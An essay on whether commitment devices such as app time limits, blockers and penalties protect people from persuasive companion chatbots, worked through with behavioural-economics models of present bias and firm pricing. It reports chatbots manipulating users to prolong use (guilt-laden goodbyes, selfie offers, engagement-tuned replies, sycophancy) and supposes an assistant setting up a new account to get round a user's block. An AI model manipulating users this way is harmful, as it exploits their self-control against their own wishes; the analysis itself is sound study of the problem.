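# Can commitment devices protect people from increasingly persuasive AI systems?

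## What a commitment device is, and what it would have to withstand

A commitment device is a restriction or penalty that people place in advance on their own later choices, such as a daily time limit on a phone app or a bet with a friend about quitting cigarettes. Economists have studied these devices since the 1950s, mostly in settings where the main obstacle is the person changing their mind. A conversational AI system can also argue against the limit and tailor its arguments to the user, and the company behind it may earn more when the limit fails. Whether commitment devices still protect people under those conditions is a newer question.

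Suppose someone spends most evenings with a companion chatbot, an app that plays a friend or partner in conversation. On Sunday they decide that an hour a night is enough and set a limit on their phone. On Tuesday, when the hour runs out, they type goodnight, and the chatbot replies "You're leaving already?" and offers to show a selfie. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives both responses as examples of how companion apps may answer a goodbye. The phone also shows a notice that time is up, with a button to ignore it. Such buttons are common. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on a prototype self-control tool, notes that users can easily ignore the app limits in Apple's Screen Time.

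### The idea and its vocabulary

The stock example of a commitment device comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to add rope if he begs for release. The economist Robert Strotz used that order as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), where he argued that people who are free to reconsider a plan will generally not follow it, even if nothing unexpected happens. They discount a pleasure by its distance from the present, so how much they value it changes as time passes. Someone who foresees this can make only plans they will carry out, or can precommit, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty" for the later self. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people act as if two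 selves took turns in command, and the one in charge now uses tricks on the one who will be in charge later. For example, people put an alarm clock across the room, or an office canteen takes lunch orders at 9:30, when nobody is hungry. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster wrote that people can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, make it available only after a delay, or keep themselves from knowing about it.

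A commitment device differs from ordinary planning in its motive. A traveller who expects to want to watch the late film normally makes sure the hotel room has a television. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) was interested in the traveller who asks for a room without a television because they expect to want to watch the film.

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) places commitment devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. A hard commitment removes an option or attaches a material penalty to it, as when a saver forfeits interest for missing an instalment. A soft commitment carries only a psychological cost or a slight inconvenience, and the paper's example is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". The one-hour limit with its ignore button is a soft commitment, whereas locking the phone in a flatmate's room would have been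 a hard one.

The usual explanation for wanting either kind is present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later, so that plans flip when the moment comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a chore. Asked in February, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. On the morning of April 1, most people would put it off. (Economists model this by shrinking every later payoff by one common factor, written β.)

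People also differ in how well they foresee the flip. A sophisticated person foresees it fully, a naive person doesn't foresee it at all, and a partially naive person foresees it but underestimates it. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only people with some sophistication would want to commit themselves, since a naive person sees no need to guard against their future self. They think most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. That mixture would explain much about the Sunday limit, since the person knew a limit was necessary but supposed a weak one would be enough.

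Take-up is the share of people offered a device who adopt it, and follow-through is the share of adopters who keep to the commitment. If a fifth of a chatbot's users accept a nightly cap and half of those keep to it, one user in ten keeps to the cap. Adopters can still escape the restriction through an override or a workaround. An override is a built-in way to lift the restriction, such as the ignore button. A workaround is a way to get the restricted thing outside the device, such as through a second account or a different chatbot.

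Bryan and colleagues define a commitment device as something that helps with plans people might fail to carry out because of themselves, rather than because of changes in prices or other agents. Tuesday night does not fit this definition well, because it involves both present bias and a message from a product whose owner profits from a longer evening. Ulysses also faced an outside opponent, but the Sirens could not control the rope or influence the men who did, because Ulysses had put wax in the rowers' ears, as Elster recalls in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000).

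### Who can lift the restriction

The sailors who could untie Ulysses could not hear the Sirens. A chatbot, however, can often influence whoever is able to lift a commitment device, so it helps to ask who that is for each device: the user, a third party, or the provider (the company that runs the AI system and earns from its use).

| Device | Hard or soft | Who can lift it | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
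| Time or message cap inside the product | Soft if one tap dismisses it, hard if the chat really stops | The user, through any override; the provider, which designs the override | Another account or chatbot |
| Break reminder | Soft | The user, by dismissing it; the provider, by rewording it or dropping it | None needed |
| Blocker from another company | Anywhere between | The user, unless the blocker has no early stop | A second device |
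| Deleted account | Hard for the lost history, soft for access | The user, by signing up again; the provider, if it kept the data | A new account |
| Self-exclusion register, which bars a person from a service for a fixed period, as in gambling | Hard | The body that runs the register, under its rules; a provider can also fail to check it | Companies outside the register |
| Money at stake | Hard | Whoever judges whether the person broke the rule | False reporting |
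| Friend who holds the password | Hard while the friend is firm | The friend; the provider, through a password reset | A second device |
| Standing instruction to an assistant | Soft, unless the provider enforces it | The user, with a new message; the provider, through training | A different assistant |

Blockers from other companies have the advantage that their makers gain nothing from a longer chat. In *Self-Control in Cyberspace*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2019) reviewed 367 apps and browser extensions for limiting digital distraction. Of these, 132 blocked access entirely and 23 capped the time. Only 50 made it harder for users to remove a block, including 25 that did not let them end a session early and 23 that required a password or a pointless chore, in one case typing a sequence of 46 arrow keys without a mistake. Ten used real-world rewards or penalties, including one that takes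 money from people who spend more than an hour a day on Facebook. But these tools also depend on what the phone's maker allows. At the time of the review, Apple did not give developers the access they needed to schedule blocks on other apps, which limited how firmly the phone's owner could commit.

Deleting an account is less final than it looks, because the provider controls both how users leave and how they return. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research on platforms that require email confirmation, allow deletion only from a desktop browser, or keep the user's data indefinitely.

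A friend who holds the password comes closest to Ulysses's crew and faces the same problem. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a lecture on self-binding, Pelc (2026) poses it as a question for graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Schelling illustrated the problem with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down, despite his clear and well-informed plea, while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Nobody thinks the sailors should have let go, but it is less obvious what a friend should do about a midnight message saying that tonight was awful and the chatbot is the only one who listens. The message may be true even if the chatbot helped to write it, and the friend may not be able to tell whether it did.

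A standing instruction is a rule that a user gives an AI assistant for later conversations, for instance to open no new topics after eleven at night. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes users who configure chatbots to structure their behaviour and reinforce their own goals. A standing instruction depends on the assistant to enforce a restriction on itself, which could work if the provider trains it to honour such rules. But the user can cancel the rule with one sentence, so the provider has to decide in advance which of the two instructions the assistant should follow.

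### Time, actions and beliefs

The Sunday limit guards only against spending more time than planned. Schelling called this problem capture or captivation, such as being glued to the television or unable to leave a novel or a mathematical puzzle. He thought an interruption sometimes frees the captive, and the case for break reminders rests entirely on this. Other captives are "as sneaky as an addict in getting back".

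People may also want protection from taking a particular action during a chat, such as buying something, donating, or disclosing a secret. Schelling listed buying expensive jewelry to please a salesperson among the voluntary acts a person might need to manage. A time cap is nearly useless here because the sale may take four minutes of the permitted sixty. A spending limit or a compulsory wait fits better. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) recommends compulsory waits, with notice required before any relapse and the right to withdraw the notice. Disclosing a secret is worse than spending in one respect, because it can't be undone, whereas a shop may refund a purchase. The same product can push people to keep chatting and to take such actions. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) offers a taxonomy of manipulative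 chatbot design, and 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes these designs as ones that keep people paying, handing over data and chatting.

Being talked into a belief differs from the other cases because the person may no longer agree with their earlier judgment. Someone who stays past a one-hour limit usually still thinks the limit was sensible, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced that a supplement cures insomnia now thinks their earlier doubt was the mistake. Present bias does not describe this change, and once it has happened, there is no option left to remove or penalize. People can avoid the conversation in advance, which is Elster's fourth means, or restrict how they act on the belief, for example by committing to wait a week before buying any remedy on a chatbot's advice. Avoiding the conversation shuts out good arguments as well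 as bad ones, and a person who has changed their mind may have learned something.

### What "optimizing against the user" can mean

These problems can arise without any intent to harm, and in the mildest case they are a side effect of training. Developers often reward a model for answers people prefer, and people like agreement, so the model tends toward flattery. De Freitas and colleagues mention this as a known concern called sycophancy.

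In a stronger version, engagement is the target. A company can test two replies to a user's goodbye on thousands of people and keep the one that makes them stay longer. If it repeats the test every week, the replies will get better at keeping people in the conversation, even if no employee ever wrote down that aim. Testing the wording of a time limit in the same way would select for wording that leads people to dismiss the limit. Companion apps have a reason to run such tests, because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues note that all of these benefit from longer use. An operator can also use the system to persuade deliberately, by instructing it to sell a product, raise money or win votes and measuring it by the result.

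Many AI products have no such aim. Someone who asks an assistant to repair a spreadsheet wants to be finished, and a provider that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message. The provider still benefits somewhat from habitual use, since a subscriber who loses interest stops paying. De Freitas and colleagues distinguish companion apps from voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which handle practical requests in neutral exchanges. They also expected one companion app, Flourish, not to use manipulative goodbyes. Flourish is a wellness app, and a public benefit corporation runs it. A limit on products like these has to withstand little beyond the user's own present bias, so the older evidence on commitment should apply fairly well.

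### What would count as protection

A device protects a person if it reduces the behaviour they wanted less of, with drawbacks they accept, and keeps doing so after the provider adapts.

A commitment device has to reduce the behaviour as a whole. Suppose a cap cuts someone's use of a companion app from two hours a night to one, but they spend the other hour on a rival chatbot. The first app's records would show a success even though the person still spends two hours a night with chatbots.

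The harm a commitment device does is harder to judge, because the earlier and later self disagree about it. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. She may run and be better off, walk anyway and lose the money, or run and be worse off, since during the session she may know more about how hard running is for her than she did when she signed. A device can also close off a choice that turns out to matter. Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and a person who deletes an AI assistant in disgust may need it for a job application the next week. Strotz was still willing to trust people's plans for themselves so long as the dates were not close, and O'Donoghue and Rabin use a similar standard, what a fully informed person would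 wish now about their own future behaviour. By that standard, the time to ask someone about the nightly limit is Sunday afternoon, and perhaps the following Sunday, but not Tuesday at the end of the hour.

The last condition is difficult to meet when the product talks and changes. A provider that loses revenue to a limit can move the override to a more convenient place, rewrite the chatbot's goodbye message, or send a message the next morning asking where the user went. It may do so on purpose, or routine testing may lead to the same changes without anyone intending them. A month-long trial of a blocker that the provider never noticed can therefore show whether people used the chatbot less and whether they minded, but not how well the blocker would work in its second year.

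## Theory: who wants to be bound, and how tightly

Suppose for now that the provider does not react, and the chatbot and the limit stay the same from week to week. Whether someone wants a limit, and how firm they make it, then depends largely on how well they predict their own behaviour. Economists have a short formula for this, and some of its results are surprising.

### The price of one more hour

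Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. In the 1990s David Laibson applied it to a single person at different moments, as O'Donoghue and Rabin recount in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000). In the version that Laibson (2018) uses in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, a person at time t values everything from then on as

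U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u is well-being in each period. The factor δ represents ordinary patience, and for choices a day apart it is so close to 1 that Laibson sets it to 1. The factor β multiplies every later payoff equally. A β of 1 means no present bias. A lower β gives today more weight relative to tomorrow, but does not affect the choice between next Tuesday and next Wednesday.

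Suppose an extra hour with the chatbot on Tuesday night gives someone 10 points of enjoyment but loses them 14 points on Wednesday through lost sleep and a bad morning, and that β is 0.6. On Monday, both the enjoyment and the bad morning are in the future, so the hour is worth 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4, and the person plans to stop. On Tuesday night the enjoyment counts in full, so the hour is worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6, and the person stays. Counting both days equally, they have lost 4 points. A commitment device would have had to outweigh the 1.6-point gain they saw on Tuesday night.

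Whether someone looks for a commitment device depends on β̂, which O'Donoghue and Rabin define as the β that person believes they will have in all future periods. A sophisticated person's β̂ equals their β, a naive person's is 1, and a partially naive person's lies in between.

Someone with a β̂ of 0.8 expects the hour to be worth 10 − 0.8 × 14 = −1.2 on Tuesday night. They expect to log off unaided, so they see no use for a limit and lose the 4 points. They are partially naive, but their awareness is too slight to change what they do. The same is true of anyone whose β̂ is above about 0.71.

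With a β̂ of 0.7, the person expects a pull of 0.2. They know they need help, so they arrange an immediate penalty of 0.5 for staying, which they think is more than enough. On Tuesday, the pull is 1.6, so they stay, incur the penalty, and end up losing 4.5.

With a β̂ of 0.6 the forecast is right. The person sets a penalty of 2, logs off, and never pays it. (The penalty has to hurt at once. If it arrived on the next day's bill, present bias would shrink it too, and it would have to exceed about 2.7 to work.)

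### Penalties that are too small

The person who half understood their problem did worse than the one who saw no problem. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, showed that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. In their model, a person decides whether to consume something harmful and can set a penalty of any size in advance for doing so. People want the smallest penalty that will stop them, so they choose one just large enough to outweigh the temptation they expect. Anyone who is sure of a forecast that is even slightly too optimistic therefore sets too small a penalty and gives in.

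Among people who fall short, those who know themselves better lose more, because they set larger penalties and incur them anyway. In the chatbot example, someone with a β̂ of 0.65 expects a pull of 0.9, sets a penalty of 1 and loses 5. As β̂ falls towards 0.6, the loss approaches 5.6, and at exactly 0.6 it drops to nothing. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that teaching people about their taste for immediate gratification can make them worse off.

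Heidhues and Kőszegi rule out simply setting the penalty at 100 by assuming that a stiffer penalty takes more effort to arrange. In their example, a gambler can sign up for the exclusion lists of nearby casinos. The penalty is the drive to the nearest casino that will still let them in, and each extra casino on the list takes more effort. A gambler who underestimates the urge will exclude too few casinos, then make the drive. But many phone settings are no harder to arrange when they are stricter, since a limit with a long password may take about as many taps as one with a short password. In those cases the result is much weaker, unless the person has another reason to keep the penalty low.

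The result also depends on the choice being all or nothing, as with a button that lifts the chat limit for the whole evening. If people can consume a little more or less, even a penalty that is too small may greatly reduce the harm. A charge for every extra minute of chat would work this way. The result also weakens if penalties come in only a few sizes, because a nearly sophisticated person who cannot fine-tune the penalty will often pick one that is big enough.

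Whether partial self-knowledge helps also depends on its form. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider a person who is unsure which of two forecasts of their own behavior is right, one accurate and one too optimistic. As the person gives more weight to the accurate forecast, they eventually buy a penalty that works. So thinking "it could be as bad as last month" may help, even if the person isn't sure of it, whereas a confident forecast that is only somewhat less optimistic than before can do harm.

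In John's *When Commitment Fails* (2016), the people closest to naive suffer most, whereas in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model it is those closest to sophisticated. John's model lets people decline commitment altogether and adds unexpected shocks that force some of them to break the contract. People with a fairly accurate view of themselves see that they would need a large penalty and might have to pay it through bad luck, so many decline. Those with only a little self-awareness think a small penalty will be enough, so they sign. In a savings experiment John ran in the Philippines, most clients chose the smallest penalty available. Both models imply that adopting a device is poor evidence that it suits the adopter.

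O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that their analysis requires people either not to learn the full truth or to keep making the mistake case by case even after recognizing it in general. Otherwise, someone who lost 4.5 on Tuesday could try a penalty of 1 on Wednesday and 2 on Thursday, and the problem would be over by the weekend. Repeating a recognized mistake seems quite plausible for chatbot users, who can know that they usually stay too long and still believe that tonight's conversation is nearly finished.

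Without a commitment device, even perfect self-knowledge has a drawback. In their earlier paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin separated activities with immediate costs, such as writing a report, from those with immediate rewards, such as seeing a film. Foresight helps with immediate costs because it shows how long a delay will really last, but it can backfire with immediate rewards. Someone who is saving a treat for Saturday but foresees giving in on Friday has less reason to hold out on Thursday and, once they realize this, less reason on Wednesday. A naive person wrongly expects to hold out, so they may wait longer. Chatting with an AI has immediate rewards, so the people who understand themselves best may have the most to gain from a limit that works.

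### Evenings when the hour is worth it

In the example so far, staying has always been a mistake. Now suppose that on some evenings the extra hour is worth 20, perhaps because the person is rehearsing for a job interview or has just had terrible news. It still costs 14 the next day, but staying is now a gain of 6 even by Sunday's standard. Let q be the share of evenings like this. A hard block saves 4 points on each ordinary evening and forfeits 6 on each valuable one, so its average gain is

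4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q

This is positive only if q is below 0.4. Someone with good reason to stay three evenings a week should refuse the block, even though without it they will also stay on the other four, when they shouldn't.

A well-chosen penalty does better than the block. On an ordinary evening, a penalty of 2 outweighs the pull of 1.6, so the person logs off. On a valuable evening, the pull is 20 − 0.6 × 14 = 11.6, so they accept the penalty and stay. The average gain is 4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q, which is positive as long as fewer than two thirds of evenings are valuable. Valuable evenings also provide the missing reason not to set the penalty at 100, since a person who expects to incur it occasionally wants it no higher than necessary.

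But the penalty works only for someone who knows how large it has to be. If the person with a β̂ of 0.7 can choose between the block and a penalty of 0.5, they will choose the penalty, because they expect it to stop them on ordinary evenings and to be only a small loss on valuable ones. In fact they will stay and incur the penalty every night. If one evening in five is valuable, the block would have gained them an average of 2 points an evening. People who misjudge their own weakness may therefore be better off with a crude device that doesn't require them to estimate it, even though it sometimes stops them when it shouldn't.

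The same trade-off appears in theories of saving. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied which options should be left open to someone who expects both temptation and new information about their own needs. They found that the best solution always includes a minimum level of savings. The counterpart for chat would be a cap on minutes that leaves the person free below it, as the one-hour limit does.

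The value of flexibility also helps explain why so few people buy commitment devices. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) models a one-off chore that takes an hour, such as joining a workplace pension plan. The cost of that hour varies from day to day with whatever else the person has to do, and every day of delay loses money. A deadline prevents procrastination but may force the person to do the chore on a day when the hour is very costly. Laibson set β at 0.7, the average cost of the hour at $20 and the loss from delay at $5 a day. If the cost of the hour can fall anywhere between $0 and $40, even someone who fully anticipates their own procrastination prefers to have no deadline. They delay, but they tend to act on a day when the hour costs little. Working through the model gives an average total cost of about $16, compared with $20 for someone who must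 act on the first day.

Partial naivety weakens demand further, and so does even a small price. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" that survives only in special conditions. When he added a $5 setup cost to the contract, demand nearly disappeared. For a person with a β̂ of 0.85, a price of $3.53 eliminated it, except where the cost of the hour varied by hundreds of dollars from day to day. In this model, sophisticated people don't lose much by procrastinating, and naive people don't notice how much they lose.

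Not all of this applies to a nightly limit. A person joins a pension plan once but can use a chatbot every evening, so a block may be worth the trouble of setting up if it works for a hundred nights. But the person also loses flexibility each time the temptation recurs. Laibson also expects that free or nearly free commitment devices may attract users, and a limit that comes with the phone is nearly free.

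In the 2018 lecture, Laibson listed only a few pure commitment devices that people use and economists did not design, including website blockers, alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand, and deleting apps to stop using them. (Laibson reports having saved thousands of hours by deleting a chess app.) People more often live under restrictions that came with something else they wanted. Colleges impose attendance rules and deadlines but advertise their climbing walls, and students choose them partly because earlier students did well there. People may benefit from restrictions they would not have asked for, so weak demand for chatbot limits would not show that the limits are useless. However, most evening chats with an AI companion take place at home, where no employer or college sets the rules and where Laibson finds that this indirect route fails.

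### When resisting is itself a cost

Under present bias, a limit helps only a person who would otherwise give in. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) offers a rival account in which a limit can also help someone who would have resisted. In its example, a person decides in the morning where to have lunch. They want a vegetarian meal but know that by noon they will crave a hamburger. They may choose a vegetarian restaurant even if they would have ordered the vegetarian dish at a place that also serves hamburgers, because resisting the hamburger is unpleasant.

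Gul and Pesendorfer describe this as a preference over menus, meaning sets of options from which the person will choose later. Each option x has a commitment value u(x), which is how good it would be if it were the only option, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option in A. The person picks the option with the highest sum of u and v. They also pay a cost of self-control, equal to the difference between the temptation value of the most tempting option and that of the one they picked.

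In the chat example, suppose logging off has a value of 0 on both scales and staying has a commitment value of −4. If the temptation value of staying is 5.6, the sum is 1.6, the same pull as before, so the person stays. Having the choice is then worth 1.6 − 5.6 = −4, the same as having to stay. This matches the present-biased person. If the temptation value is only 3, the sum is −1 and the person logs off, but having the choice is worth −3 because resisting temptation lowers their welfare by 3 points. A block on the extra hour is then worth 3 points a night, even though it doesn't reduce their chatting.

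On this account, a limit with an ignore button is a poor substitute for a block, since the person still has to resist the extra hour. But a limit can be useful even if nobody reaches it. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) give the example of a small compulsory pension contribution, which can help a tempted saver who would have saved more anyway, because it leaves less money to be tempted by. Such a contribution does nothing for a saver with present bias. By the same reasoning, a two-hour cap might help someone who never chats for more than an hour.

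The accounts also differ on what it means when people refuse a device. For Gul and Pesendorfer, a person's choices show what is good for that person, so if their theory predicts that someone will want a block and that person turns it down, the theory is wrong about that person. In the present-bias model, the refusal may be a mistake, as it is for the person with a β̂ of 0.8. Low take-up of chatbot limits could therefore mean that few people have a problem or that few foresee one, and it is impossible to tell which from take-up figures alone.

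Gul and Pesendorfer's formula depends on set betweenness, which means that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. So only the most tempting option on a menu causes discomfort. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might add up. For example, a companion app might offer a selfie, an unfinished story and a game at the end of the evening. Switching off any of these helps if the temptations add up, but if only the strongest counts, switching off the selfies achieves nothing as long as the story is more tempting.

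Telling the two accounts apart requires finding people who want an option removed even though they expect to resist it, and then checking whether they do resist when it remains. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) reports a laboratory test of this kind. Participants did a tedious task for pay and could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Beforehand, they ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, choosing whether to read it, and receiving it for certain. A random draw then decided which arrangement each participant got, so some people who had asked for no access faced the choice anyway.

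Between 23% and 36% of participants ranked no access to the story first, the choice second and the story last, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them. People rank the options this way when resisting takes effort. Only 2.5% had rankings that fitted the standard present-bias model. The ranking alone is not conclusive, because someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of giving in would also put the choice in the middle. So Toussaert asked participants what they expected to do, and virtually all of those with the self-control ranking expected to resist. When they faced the choice, only one of them read the story, compared with over 20% of the other participants. People also did worse on the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took some effort.

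These shares are weak evidence of how common each type is among heavy users of companion chatbots, because a stranger's anecdote is a mild temptation and most participants resisted it. But researchers could use the same method with those users. They could ask them on Sunday whether they want a block and what they expect to do without one, then withhold it at random from some who asked for it. If the users denied the block log off on time anyway but find the evenings harder than users with the block do, a study that only counts hours of chat will understate the block's benefit.

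## Theory: what changes when the provider responds

So far, the chatbot in the example has behaved the same way every evening. Now suppose the provider can change what happens when the hour runs out. An extra hour still brings 10 points of enjoyment tonight and takes away 14 tomorrow, so a person with a β of 0.6 feels a pull of 1.6 towards staying. A goodbye that sounds hurt, a promised selfie or a story broken off at the exciting part adds some amount s, raising the pull to 1.6 + s.

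A penalty of 2 was enough for a person who knew themselves perfectly, but it now fails once s exceeds 0.4. The person then stays, incurs the penalty and loses 6 points, compared with 4 without the device.

Self-knowledge is no longer enough, because the person also has to guess s, and the provider can choose s after seeing the penalty. Suppose the most it can add is 3. A safe penalty then has to exceed 4.6. But on evenings when the extra hour is worth 20, the person stays and incurs whatever penalty they have set. If a share q of evenings are like that, a penalty of 5 yields an average gain of

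4(1 − q) − 5q = 4 − 9q

Ignoring any discomfort the goodbye causes, a penalty of 6 is worthwhile only if fewer than four evenings in nine are valuable, whereas a penalty of 2 was worthwhile up to two thirds. At a penalty of 6, the person might as well use a hard block. A persuasive provider can therefore make people worse off even if it never persuades them, because they need a cruder defence.

In practice, even a hard block works like a penalty for staying, equal to the effort of the easiest workaround. If opening a second account on an old tablet takes 5 points' worth of effort, the block works like a penalty of 5 and fails when s exceeds 3.4. If an AI assistant will find another companion app, create the account and copy over the chat history, the effort might fall to 1. The block then fails without any persuasion, because 1.6 is already more than 1, and the person ends the night 5 points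 down. The assistant may come from a different company and have done only what its user asked.

### A better hour or a harder goodbye

How much harm persuasion does depends on what s consists of. Suppose s is 1 and the person has set the penalty of 2. If the extra point comes from a story they enjoy, staying gives them 11 tonight, and they end up 5 points worse off. If it comes from guilt about leaving, the hour is no better than before, and they lose the full 6. Guilt also hurts people who resist it. Someone with a penalty of 3 logs off on time but still loses a point to guilt every night.

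Extra enjoyment at least has some value. If it exceeds 4, the hour is worthwhile even by Sunday's standard, and the person should want to lift the limit. Below 4, it can still do harm, because the person would have stopped if the chatbot had been duller.

A large enough charge can separate these cases. *On the feasibility of market solutions to self-control problems* (Kőszegi, 2005) sets the right charge on a harmful good at 1 − β times the future harm, the part that a present-biased person ignores. For the chatbot this is 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 an hour. Tuesday's pull then becomes 1.6 − 5.6 = −4, the same value the person gave the hour on Sunday. Extra enjoyment now overcomes the charge only if it exceeds 4, as it should. Guilt of more than 4 would also overcome the charge, although it shouldn't. Kőszegi assumes that the government returns the revenue to consumers, so the charge changes what people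 do without making them poorer on average. For cigarettes, Kőszegi puts the charge above $3 a pack even for people with small self-control problems, and possibly as high as $12.

### Why firms rarely sell strong devices

In principle a firm could sell this kind of restraint, since people who know their weakness would pay for it. In 2004 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier modelled a firm that sets a joining fee and a price per use. Kőszegi illustrates their result with a gym. Exercise is unpleasant now and its benefits come later, so a sophisticated customer will pay a large fee up front for cheap visits, which will get them to the gym more often. A naive customer likes the same contract because they overestimate how often they will go. They overpay for the membership, but the low price per visit still encourages them to exercise.

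For things that are pleasant now and harmful later, the firm instead charges more per use than the use costs it. A companion app priced like this would be cheap to join and expensive by the hour. Sophisticated users would value the hourly price because it would help them limit their use. Naive users would ignore it because they expect to chat very little, but it would still restrain them somewhat. If these were the only effects, the market would give users a good deal of help with self-control.

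But this assumes that customers can't buy elsewhere. Kőszegi points out that no contract with one seller can commit a person to paying a high price for hamburgers, because other sellers will offer them at the ordinary price. Those rivals profit from the weakness that the first firm was helping the customer manage. A charge of 5.6 an hour on one companion app would therefore mostly send people to another. Contracts that encourage good habits don't have this problem, because a gym with expensive visits won't draw customers away from one with cheap visits. Kőszegi concludes that governments are uniquely placed to restrain harmful consumption, because they can raise the price everywhere at once.

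Firms can also make more money with contracts other than a simple joining fee and price per use. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) models a single firm that can offer any contracts to customers who differ in how well they foresee a change in their own tastes. In one example, a casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After one game, they will want ten more and pay up to $5 for each. The casino offers a standard rate of $6 a game, and a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99. Naive visitors choose the promotion because they expect to leave after the free game, but they end up playing all eleven. Sophisticated visitors choose the standard rate because they know that at $6 a game they will stop after one.

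The standard rate is thus a commitment device, and the casino is willing to sell it to people who would otherwise stay away. Similarly, a provider would be willing to sell a plan that really stops after an hour if its wariest customers insisted on one. But the casino earns $49.99 from a visitor who fails to predict their own behaviour, compared with $6 from one who predicts it correctly. Profit also rises with naivety in the general model, so the firm has no reason to steer other customers towards the strong device.

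The casino's offer works because the casino knows how the visitor's tastes will change and the visitor doesn't. Eliaz and Spiegler defend this assumption by pointing to the many marketing experts firms employ. A provider with records of how thousands of users responded to each goodbye message would have an even greater advantage. They also note that a firm may cause the change in tastes itself, for instance by giving a free trial that gets people hooked. A chatbot can provide the trial and make the sales pitch in the same conversation.

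### Why competition may not help

Competition doesn't put an end to this when customers are even slightly naive about their self-control, because a rival can win them away from a binding contract. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) explain why in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*. Suppose a lender offers a loan with a fixed repayment schedule and no way to change it. A rival can offer the same schedule on slightly better terms, but add an option to postpone part of the first instalment for a fee. Borrowers think they won't use the option, so they prefer the rival's loan. When the instalment is due, they postpone part of it and pay the fee.

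The same thing could happen with chat plans. One provider sells a plan that stops after an hour. A rival sells a slightly cheaper plan with a button that extends the evening for an immediate charge of 1.5. Someone with a β̂ of 0.7 expects a pull of only 0.2, which is less than the charge, so they expect never to press the button and take the cheaper plan. On Tuesday the pull is 1.6. They press the button and end up 5.5 points worse off, and this happens every night. Someone with a β̂ of 0.61, who is almost exactly right about themselves, expects a pull of 1.46 and makes the same mistake.

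If other providers copy the button, they will compete by lowering the plan's price, and the button will stay. In the credit model, competition likewise affects only how much money borrowers get up front, and lenders offer the same repayment options as a monopolist would. Borrowers are also worse off because they underestimate what the loan will cost them and so borrow too much.

In this model, borrowers lose by overestimating their self-control but not by underestimating it. The same is true of the chat plan. Someone with a β̂ of 0.5 expects a pull of 3, realizes they would press a button priced at 1.5, and pays a little more for the plan without the button.

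Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning disproportionately large penalties for postponing small repayments. If a borrower can postpone a little for a small fee, a small misjudgement leads to only a small loss. The equivalent for chat would be a button that allows five more minutes at a time instead of the whole evening. This helps people who slightly misjudge their own self-control, but very naive people could still press the button twelve times.

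An honest competitor might instead try to teach people what the button will do to them. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded attributes, consumer myopia, and information suppression in competitive markets*, identify a "curse of debiasing" that makes such teaching unprofitable. Their standard example is a printer with expensive ink. A customer who learns about the ink can still buy the printer, if it is cheap, and avoid buying the expensive ink. Likewise, a chatbot user who learns about the button from the honest provider can still buy a rival's discounted plan and turn on a separate blocker at bedtime, so the honest provider loses the sale.

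Lending offers some support for these models. Credit cards typically charge no interest if the customer repays everything within a month, but Heidhues and Kőszegi note that someone who carries over even $1 pays interest on all purchases. The models fit companion apps less well when the provider charges a flat monthly fee. But a provider that sells advertising gains from the extra hour even if the button is free, because the user sees more ads.

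### One person's limit and everyone's

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models companies that earn money this way. Each company first chooses how addictive to make its platform. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides their time among them. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but once the user has joined, each further minute is more attractive relative to stopping. Companies therefore have to trade off getting people to join against keeping them on longer.

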